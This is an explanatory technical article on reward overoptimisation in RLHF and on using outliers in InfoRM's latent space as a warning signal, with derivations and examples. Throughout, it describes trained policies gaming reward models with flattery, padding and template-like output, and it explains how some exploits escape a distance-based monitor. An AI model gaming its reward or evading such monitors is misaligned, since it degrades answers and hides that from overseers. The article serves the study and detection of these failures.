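# Outliers in a reward model's latent space as a warning of reward overoptimisation

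## Reward overoptimisation and the need for a warning signal

Reward overoptimisation occurs when the score a language model trains on keeps rising but its answers stop improving or get worse. It arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second network, the reward model, learns from human judgements to score answers, and the language model then trains to raise that score. The score only approximates what people want, so a language model trained hard enough learns to give answers that the reward model scores too highly. Much of the literature calls this "reward hacking", and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several more near-synonyms.

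Developers want to know when overoptimisation starts. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, proposed watching for outliers in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. In their experiments, overoptimisation coincided with answers landing far from ordinary ones in that representation. The main attraction of this method is that it requires no human judge.

### The three stages of RLHF

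*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the pipeline that later work used as a template. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. All later stages start from the resulting SFT model, and its responses serve as the reference for what a normal response looks like.

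Reward modelling comes next. Labellers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them, so that each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To connect scores with choices, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

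$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs in which labellers preferred $y_w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other, and large when it scores lower. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

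The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. A raw score therefore has no meaning by itself, and no fixed score could mark the point where responses become suspect. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, now called the policy, starts as another copy of the SFT model. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

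$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the SFT model's. It is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the SFT model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows fast when the policy often generates text that the SFT model almost never would. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the score, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the SFT model to raise its score.

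Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty specifically to limit overoptimisation. Most implementations of RLHF still include it, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in September 2026, although Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of a longer training process.

### The overoptimisation curve

The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on, and the gold reward is the true quality that this score stands for. In overoptimisation, both rise at first during training, then the gold reward levels off or falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

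Lambert points out that overoptimisation differs somewhat from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but proxy reward is not the actual goal. Symptoms in early chat models included stock phrases, hedging, flattery and needless apology. Some policies repeated rare tokens that happened to raise the score.

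Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the curve systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

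Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, the curves fitted two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty coefficient above) controls the later loss, and each method has its own values for both. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond it the policy is worse than the SFT model it started from.

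A trainer who knew $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could use the formula to stop at the peak gold score, but Gao and colleagues needed gold scores to fit them. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was gentler. More preference data also helped. A larger policy did not noticeably worsen overoptimisation, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In these runs, the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The widely used KL penalty made the policy settle earlier along the same curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods, since reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-$n$ does, and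 a policy can change in ways that raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward.

It is reasonable to doubt a curve that treats another neural network's scores as the true reward, but similar curves have appeared under other conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward and found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well.

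Nor does collecting more preferences make the problem go away cheaply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward that a policy could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That is extremely slow. To double that square-root term, a lab with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. (They tested best-of-$n$ and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, so the law still needs checking on actual reinforcement learning.)

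### A current case

The problem also persists with newer kinds of reward than the one Gao and colleagues studied. Many developers now train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for each prompt. A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in this way on medical questions, with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policy on a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge graded the responses to give the proxy reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them to give the gold reward.

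Both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell further, to about 22 points below its peak. Late responses in that run were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

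The stronger judge is also an imperfect measure of quality. As Yang and colleagues argue, a judge that was always too harsh by the same amount would lower the gold curve without changing its shape. But a judge whose errors grew as the policy's style changed could change the curve's shape, and nearly all their configurations were run only once. The template-like responses still make a genuine decline in quality the more likely explanation. This case provides no evidence about outliers, because the proxy was a prompted judge and the researchers did not examine its internal representations.

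### Why the trainer usually cannot see the turn

The medical run's reward on the training prompts averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600, while its gold score was falling. Proxy reward cannot reveal when quality starts to fall, because training raises it whether or not quality improves. KL divergence also climbs steadily through a typical run, without any distinct change when the gold score peaks.

Outside simulations, no gold reward is available. Aouad and colleagues describe it as "never observed", and the substitutes are slow or costly. Suppose people prefer the current policy to an earlier checkpoint 52% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 50% with modest confidence (two standard errors) takes about 2,500 human comparisons. Repeating the test every 20 steps over a 600-step run takes 75,000 comparisons, more than many projects could collect at all, let alone while the run is paused.

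Using a strong model as judge is more practical, and it is the main alternative to any cheaper signal. Yang and colleagues put the price of their gold judge at 20 times that of the training judge. They could afford it for periodic checks but not for every response. This approach also requires a better judge than the one used in training, which a lab that already trains against its best available judge may not have. A free signal from inside the reward model, if it works, would help both when a better judge is too expensive to run on every response and when none is available.

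### Latent representations and outliers

A reward model computes much more than a score. As it processes a prompt and response, it produces at each token a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes what the network has extracted from the text so far. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the hidden state at the last token goes through one linear layer to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

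The vector $h(x,y)$ is the latent representation of the response, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors, typically with thousands of dimensions. (InfoRM computes its score from a compressed vector instead.) The weights $w$ define a single direction in that space. Any movement at right angles to $w$ leaves the score unchanged, so two responses can have the same score and lie far apart. The representation therefore contains information that is missing from the score, and reading it takes very little extra computation because the reward model has already computed it for every response.

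The reference set consists of the latent representations of the SFT model's responses to a large set of prompts. An outlier is a response whose representation lies far from this set, by some chosen measure of distance.

This definition of an outlier doesn't refer to quality, so it is an empirical claim that outliers are associated with overoptimised responses, the ones that earn proxy reward through the reward model's errors. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the policy's responses, and an answer much better than anything the SFT model could write might also land far from the cloud. A response might also exploit the reward model and still land inside the cloud.

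### Four tests for a warning

A warning signal of this kind is useful only if it passes four tests.

A warning signal must track true quality. This is hard to establish because almost anything that grows during training, such as the number of steps completed, will correlate with a decline in quality that comes late in training. Convincing evidence must include policies that moved far from the SFT model and stayed good, and show that the signal gave no warning for them.

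The warning must come before the damage, or at least most of it. In the medical run, an alarm would have been most useful around step 240. The trainer would have learned from an alarm at step 600 only that 360 steps of computation had been wasted.

A warning signal must raise few false alarms, or trainers will soon learn to ignore it. A monitor that checks every 20 steps makes 30 checks in a 600-step run. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 79% of healthy runs will trigger at least one.

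The warning signal must also work on new data and larger models. A researcher with a gold reward can adjust the alarm threshold until it fits the known peak, but a trainer without one has to apply a threshold chosen elsewhere to different prompts and probably a larger reward model. The trainer can't check during the run whether that threshold still indicates overoptimisation.

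## Why responses that exploit a reward model might be outliers

Machine-learning models tend to be accurate only on inputs that resemble their training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treated this as a particular danger for learned rewards, because an agent in training keeps reaching situations missing from the reward model's data. In an Atari experiment, the researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply.

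For language models, the argument that exploits should be outliers runs as follows:

1. A reward model's scores are reliable only for responses similar to those in its training comparisons.
2. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores wherever they lie.
3. Far from the training data, nothing has corrected the reward model's errors, so some unfamiliar responses score much too high.
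4. The policy will therefore find many of its exploits among unfamiliar responses, far from what the SFT model usually writes.

There is some direct evidence that the mismatch between training data and policy does harm. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained the reward model at intervals during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to comparisons of responses that the current policy was likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model can predict preferences well on the original distribution of responses and badly on the optimised policy's, so good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule the problem out.

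A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how optimisation finds a rare error. A language model can give three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Probability before training | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sound on typical output, where A has higher quality and higher reward than B, but C has the lowest quality and the highest reward. With the KL penalty added, the example reproduces the overoptimisation curve. The best policy for a given penalty coefficient $\beta$ is found by multiplying each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. As $\beta$ falls, average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 because probability moves from B to A, then drops towards 0.4 as probability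 moves to C.

C is rare, but a rare response need not be an outlier. The exact wording of almost any long response has a tiny probability under the SFT model, yet most long responses have representations well inside the ordinary cloud. Errors on responses far outside the cloud don't always matter either. A reward model can score a strange response much too low without doing much harm, since training will steer the policy away from it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found, in theory and in simulation, that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. The argument therefore concerns responses that score highly and lie far from the cloud, and it needs a measure of distance that reflects how little the reward model has learned about them.

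### Deriving a worst-case reward

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) derived such a measure for InfoRM in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* by working out how low a response's true reward could be, given the comparisons in the training data. They assume the reward is linear, $r = \theta^\top h$, where $h$ is short for the latent representation $h(x,y)$ and $\theta$ is the vector of final weights. Training gives an estimate $\hat\theta$ of the true weights.

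Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a preference depends only on $\theta^\top(h_w - h_l)$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ represent the preferred and rejected responses. A comparison therefore gives information about $\theta$ only in the direction in which the two responses differ. The matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_{w,i}-h_{l,i})(h_{w,i}-h_{l,i})^\top$$

summarises how much the responses in $n$ comparisons differ in each direction. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that if the true reward is linear in fixed features, then with high probability the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate:

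$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le B$$

Here $B$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and long in directions where they hardly differed.

The next step is to find the weights in the ellipsoid that give a response its lowest reward. Let $\Delta = \theta - \hat\theta$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths, so

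$$\Delta^\top h = (\Sigma^{1/2}\Delta)^\top(\Sigma^{-1/2}h) \;\ge\; -\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}\Delta\|\;\|\Sigma^{-1/2}h\| \;\ge\; -\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

One point on the surface of the ellipsoid attains this limit exactly, so the worst-case reward is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\theta^\top h \;=\; \hat\theta^\top h \;-\; \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

This is the estimated reward minus a constant times a kind of distance. Miao and colleagues then replace $\Sigma$ with the covariance matrix of the SFT responses' representations, $\Sigma_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and measure $h$ from the SFT mean $\mu$. The square root becomes

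$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

which is the Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the mean that counts each direction in units of its own spread. (The IBL penalty that they add to training has the same form.)

Pessimism means choosing actions by their worst plausible reward. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates. Zhu and colleagues showed why it can be necessary with an example involving four actions. Picking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the number of comparisons $n$, while the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

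### An example with two features

Suppose that $h$ has two coordinates, both with a mean of zero over the SFT responses. The first measures how fully a response answers the question, and it varies widely, with a standard deviation of 2. The second measures how effusively the response signs off. SFT responses nearly all end in the same way, so its standard deviation is only 0.2. Let the estimated weights be $\hat\theta = (1, 1)$ and let $\sqrt{B} = 0.5$, with $\Sigma_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ in place of $\Sigma$. The ellipsoid is then

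$$4\,\Delta_1^2 + 0.04\,\Delta_2^2 \le 0.25$$

The weight on a full answer must lie between 0.75 and 1.25, but the weight on an effusive ending could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. The comparisons do not even settle whether effusiveness makes a response better or worse. Now compare two responses:

| | Full answer, $h=(4,0)$ | Effusive ending, $h=(0,4)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 4 | 4 |
| Straight-line distance from the mean | 4 | 4 |
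| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 20 |
| Lowest plausible reward | 3 | −6 |
| Highest plausible reward | 5 | 14 |

The Mahalanobis distance separates the two responses, even though the reward model gives them the same score and ordinary distance does not distinguish them. It divides by the spread in each direction, which puts the effusive response 20 standard deviations from the mean.

Miao and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe their penalty as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning. In their first definition, a pessimistic policy is evaluated with the single set of weights that makes its average reward lowest. Their final formula uses the worst weights for each response separately, which can only lower the total. For example, if a policy's responses are represented by $(0,4)$ half the time and $(0,-4)$ the other half, its average representation is zero, so its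 average reward is zero whatever the weights. The formula still subtracts 10 from the reward for every response. This difference may make the penalty too harsh, but it doesn't matter for a monitor that examines responses one at a time.

### A similar bound for standard reward models

The derivation above was for InfoRM, but Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, had already reached a bound of the same form for the last layer of a standard reward model. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the estimate, then with high probability

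$$|r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)| \;\le\; b\,\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h} \;+\; \text{const}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{w,i}h_{w,i}^\top + h_{l,i}h_{l,i}^\top\big)$$

The number $b$ depends on the preference data and the confidence level. The small term $\lambda I$ ensures that $M$ has an inverse. The bound is larger for responses whose representations don't resemble those in the preference data.

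Zhang and colleagues look only at the last layer because the two parts of a reward model learn from very different amounts of data. The representation comes largely from pretraining on huge quantities of text, while the final weights come entirely from the preference comparisons, so the weights are more likely to be the weak point. In earlier work they cite, retraining only the last layer on data free of a spurious correlation made a network much more robust to that correlation.

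The proof treats the network as infinitely wide. In that limit, the true reward is a linear function of the representation plus a remainder. Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the linear part as before, and the constant bounds the remainder. Zhang and colleagues don't show that this constant is small, so in a real network it could outweigh the distance term. They drop the constant when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them. But the remainder itself can differ between responses, and distance doesn't measure that part of the error.

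Another weakness of $M$ is that it sums whole representations rather than the differences between paired responses. If both responses in every pair shared a component, it would cancel out of every comparison and its weight would remain unknown, but the direction would still appear well covered in $M$. For these reasons, the theorem is better read as a motivation for the distance measure than as a guarantee. The stronger support comes from the simulations, in which the measure rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward.

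### How well the assumptions hold

InfoRM computes the score from the latent representation with a small neural network, not a linear reward head. Such a network is roughly linear near any given response, but the approximation gets worse with distance, and the responses in question are distant. The linear assumption fits a standard reward model better. Yet Miao and colleagues report that exploits reliably appeared as outliers only in InfoRM's latent space, and that outliers in a standard reward model's space did not reliably indicate exploits. Because the derivation fits best where they found the pattern weakest, it can't be the main explanation of their results.

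Their assumption that the features have a mean of zero is unnecessary. They justify it by saying that InfoRM's training pulls representations towards a normal distribution centred on zero. But subtracting one independent draw from another cancels the mean if both come from the same distribution, so the average of $(h_w-h_l)(h_w-h_l)^\top$ is twice the covariance matrix whatever the mean is.

Miao and colleagues insert the centring term $\mu$ after completing the derivation. Zhu and colleagues supply the missing reason, which is that only differences between rewards are meaningful, so a response's reward has to be measured from some reference. Suppose the training data compare just two responses, with representations $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The comparison gives no information about the weight on the first coordinate, so the uncentred distance of $(1,1)$ is unlimited. Measured from $(1,0)$, its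 distance is at most 1. Repeating the derivation for $\theta^\top(h-\mu)$ instead of $\theta^\top h$ gives the centred distance directly.

The most doubtful assumption is that the preference data consist of independent responses from the SFT model. This would be roughly true in a pipeline like the one Ouyang and colleagues described, where labellers compare responses from the developer's own models. It was not true in the main experiments of Miao and colleagues. They trained their SFT models on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared online, and their reward models on Anthropic's preference data, whose responses Zhang and colleagues describe as coming from a large, unknown language model. A response can therefore be typical of the SFT model but unlike the reward model's training data, or the reverse.

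Even when the SFT model writes both responses, they are not independent, because they answer the same prompt. Whatever the representation encodes about the prompt tends to cancel when the two are compared. The SFT covariance includes this variation between prompts, so it overstates how much the comparisons have tested the directions that encode the prompt. A policy could move far along one of these directions without its distance rising much. Calculating $\Sigma$ directly from the preference pairs would avoid both problems, and a developer who trained the reward model already has the pairs.

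### Uncertainty is different from error

The actual error in a reward may be anything up to the bound. In the two-feature example, the effusive response could be worth anything from −6 to 14. If the true weight on effusiveness is 1, its score of 4 is exactly right despite a distance of 20. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes a similar link between uncertainty and reward error, and there too uncertainty sets only an upper limit.

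Before training, a distant response is as likely to be underrated as overrated, but optimisation selects for high scores and therefore for errors that inflate the score. Suppose that 1,000 styles of response are equally good, with a true reward of zero. Half are familiar, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other half are unfamiliar, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. The best-scoring familiar style will get about 0.6, and the best-scoring unfamiliar style about 6. A policy that maximises the score will therefore end up with an unfamiliar style, even though its true reward is zero. After heavy optimisation, a distant response with a high score is probably overrated.

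The argument is still incomplete, because an overrated response could be just as good as an ordinary one. All 1,000 styles in the example have the same true reward, so the gold reward would stay flat. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that optimisation does not cause overoptimisation if errors are independent of true quality and very large errors are rare enough. Gao and colleagues did observe a decline, so the proof suggests that error and quality are related, but it doesn't explain why responses with large errors are worse. Most departures from normal text plausibly make a response worse, as with the repeated headers and placeholder lists in the science run described earlier.

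### Exploits of familiar features

A policy can also exploit a feature that is common in the preference data, such as length. If labellers tend to prefer longer answers, the data will contain many comparisons between long and short responses, and the reward model will learn a precise positive weight on length. More data of the same kind would only make that weight more precise. The ellipsoid covers the sampling error in estimating what labellers prefer, but not any difference between what they prefer and what is good.

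Padding a response need not take it far from the mean either. Miao and colleagues used latent spaces of 128 or 256 dimensions. If SFT representations are normally distributed in 128 dimensions, a typical response already has a Mahalanobis distance of about 11.3, because small deviations in many directions add up. Moving it three standard deviations along a single direction raises the distance only to about 11.7, and more than a quarter of ordinary responses are further out than that. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a related failure in classifiers that learn a spurious correlation. Their uncertainty estimates rely on the same correlation, so they can be highly confident about points they get wrong.

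Distance is better at detecting exploitation when the spurious feature usually accompanies a good one. Suppose that length and detail each have a standard deviation of 1 among SFT responses, with a correlation of 0.95. On these two features alone, a response two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.0. A response that is equally long but has only average detail has a distance of 6.4, although neither value is unusual by itself, because the Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlation that padding breaks. Even in 128 dimensions, the padded response would have a distance of about 12.9, further out than about 99% of ordinary responses.

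This works only if the latent space represents length and detail separately. If the reward model has merged them into one coordinate, a padded response is mapped to the same place as a detailed one would be. An information bottleneck might encourage such merging, since it discards whatever is not needed to predict the labels. Miao and colleagues argue that the bottleneck instead removes length as an irrelevant feature, and policies trained against InfoRM did write substantially shorter responses than those trained against a standard reward model. But length does help to predict the labels, so the training objective does not favour discarding it unless other features already carry the same information.

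### Good responses that are unusual

Conversely, an unusually good response can be an outlier, and pessimism then penalises it. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) gives an example with three actions, the third of which is the best. The dataset has many comparisons of the first action with the second, few of the second with the third, and none of the first with the third. With suitable proportions, the ordinary estimate ranks the second action above the third, and the pessimistic correction does not help because it penalises the third for having so little data.

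In the theory of Zhu and colleagues, the reward that a pessimistic policy loses compared with the best policy is at most a constant times the distance between the best policy's average representation and the reference point. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the best responses lie further out. The same result holds for a comparison with any other policy, so a pessimistic policy will do nearly as well as the best one that the data cover well.

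Outliers are easier to use for monitoring than for a penalty, because a developer can check each one before acting on it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs to decide when to defer to a human. An excellent but unfamiliar response is worth checking too, because the reward model's high score for it is no more trustworthy than its score for an exploit.

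The direction of a response may also help to separate improvement from exploitation. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates a local preference direction from the difference between chosen and rejected responses in the reward model's representation. It treats a response as suspect only if the response scores higher than the preferred one and departs from it in a direction that fits poorly with the local preference. This rule would not flag a response that went unusually far in the preferred direction, whereas the Mahalanobis distance is the same for equal moves from the mean in opposite directions.

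## Training a reward model whose latent space can be monitored

Distances in a latent space can reflect only the information it encodes. A reward model starts from the SFT model, so its hidden state encodes whatever helps to predict text, including topic, language and tone. The Bradley-Terry loss does little to remove this information, so a response could be an outlier just because its topic is unusual. InfoRM's training penalises information that doesn't help to predict preferences.

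### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the preference label, which records which of two responses a labeller chose, and let $S$ be the latent representation of the pair. Their mutual information is

$$I(S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid S)$$

Here $H(Y)$, the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about the label before seeing $S$, and $H(Y \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. When both outcomes are equally likely, $H(Y)$ is one bit, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so a representation can contain at most that much information about the label.

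Now let $X$ be the full text, meaning the prompt and both responses. A representation that simply copied $X$ would reveal as much about $Y$ as possible, but it would also keep everything irrelevant. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, is a compromise. It looks for the representation that maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S)$$

The weight $\beta$ (unrelated to the coefficients called $\beta$ earlier) sets the price of each unit of information that $S$ keeps about the text.

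*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made the method practical for neural networks. In tests on recognising handwritten digits, a bottleneck with $\beta = 0.001$ cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. When $\beta$ rose above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply. The representation then held less than 3.3 bits about each image, which is too little to tell ten digits apart.

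Before InfoRM, *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (2018) applied a bottleneck to imitation learning and to inferring rewards from behaviour, and *Variational Reward Estimator Bottleneck* (2020) applied one to a learned reward for task-oriented dialogue. InfoRM extended the method to reward models that learn from preferences between a language model's responses.

### InfoRM's objective

In 2024, Miao and colleagues set out to maximise

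$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

The second term is now conditional on the label. It measures how much information about the text the latent representation contains once the label is known, which is a natural definition of irrelevant information.

In practice, the conditional form changes very little. The network computes $S$ from the text without seeing the label, so the information in $S$ splits exactly into two parts:

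$$I(X;S) = I(S;Y) + I(X;S \mid Y)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $(1+\beta)\,I(S;Y) - \beta\,I(X;S)$. This is the ordinary information bottleneck with $\beta$ replaced by $\beta/(1+\beta)$, so 0.1 becomes 0.091.

### From the objective to a loss

A developer cannot calculate either mutual information exactly, because both depend on the distribution of latent representations over all possible texts. Miao and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound, as Alemi and colleagues did. The bound replaces each unknown distribution with a known one.

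For the label, the replacement is the probability $q(Y \mid S)$ that the reward model itself predicts. Predictions that differ from the true probabilities can only raise the average log loss, so $\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y \mid S)]$ is at least $H(Y \mid S)$, and

$$I(S;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid S)\big]$$

Training cannot change $H(Y)$, so only the last term matters. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it is the usual ranking loss with the sign reversed.

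For the latent representation, the replacement is a standard normal distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every coordinate. The encoder, the part of the network that produces $S$, gives a probability distribution $p(S \mid X)$ instead of a single point. Its average KL divergence from the standard normal is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S \mid X)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big] \;=\; I(X;S) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

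where $p(S)$ is the distribution of $S$ over all texts. The last term is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on $I(X;S)$. Penalising it therefore has two effects. It limits how much the representation reveals about the text, and it pulls the whole cloud of representations towards a standard normal shape.

Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the latent representations of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, and let $g$ be the network that turns a latent representation into a reward. The final loss is

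$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

It is the ordinary reward-model loss plus a penalty on each response's latent distribution.

### Building the network

InfoRM takes the hidden state $h(x,y)$ from a language-model backbone, as a standard reward model does. A linear layer then converts it into $2K$ numbers, where $K$ is the dimension of the latent space. Half of them form a mean vector $m$, and the other half form a vector of spreads $\tau$. During training, the model adds random noise to the mean:

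$$s = m(x,y) + \tau(x,y)\odot\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Writing the random draw this way keeps the randomness in $\varepsilon$, so gradients can pass through $m$ and $\tau$ to the rest of the network. A small multilayer network $g$ then maps $s$ to the reward.

These additions are tiny relative to the model. The hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 4,096 numbers, so the linear layer has about a million weights when $K = 128$. Training requires only the usual preference data, and Miao and colleagues made a single pass through it to avoid overfitting.

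In 2024, Miao and colleagues tried latent spaces of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions and $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. GPT-4 judged policies trained against InfoRM to be best with 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$. Both were the largest values tried, so the best setting could have been higher. In 2025, Miao and colleagues considered 128 and 256 dimensions and again recommended $\beta = 0.1$. They advised against a larger $\beta$ because it might remove useful information.

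A developer could add InfoRM to an existing pipeline as a separate monitor, without using it to train the policy. In many of the 2024 plots, the policy had trained against a standard reward model, and InfoRM only supplied the latent space in which to examine its responses. This setup would take more compute than using InfoRM as the reward model, because a second network would have to process every response.

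### Why ordinary responses crowd together

The penalty is a sum over coordinates. For one coordinate with mean $m$ and spread $\tau$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m^2 + \tau^2 - 1 - \ln \tau^2\big)$$

| Mean | Spread | KL divergence (nats) | Addition to the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.18 |

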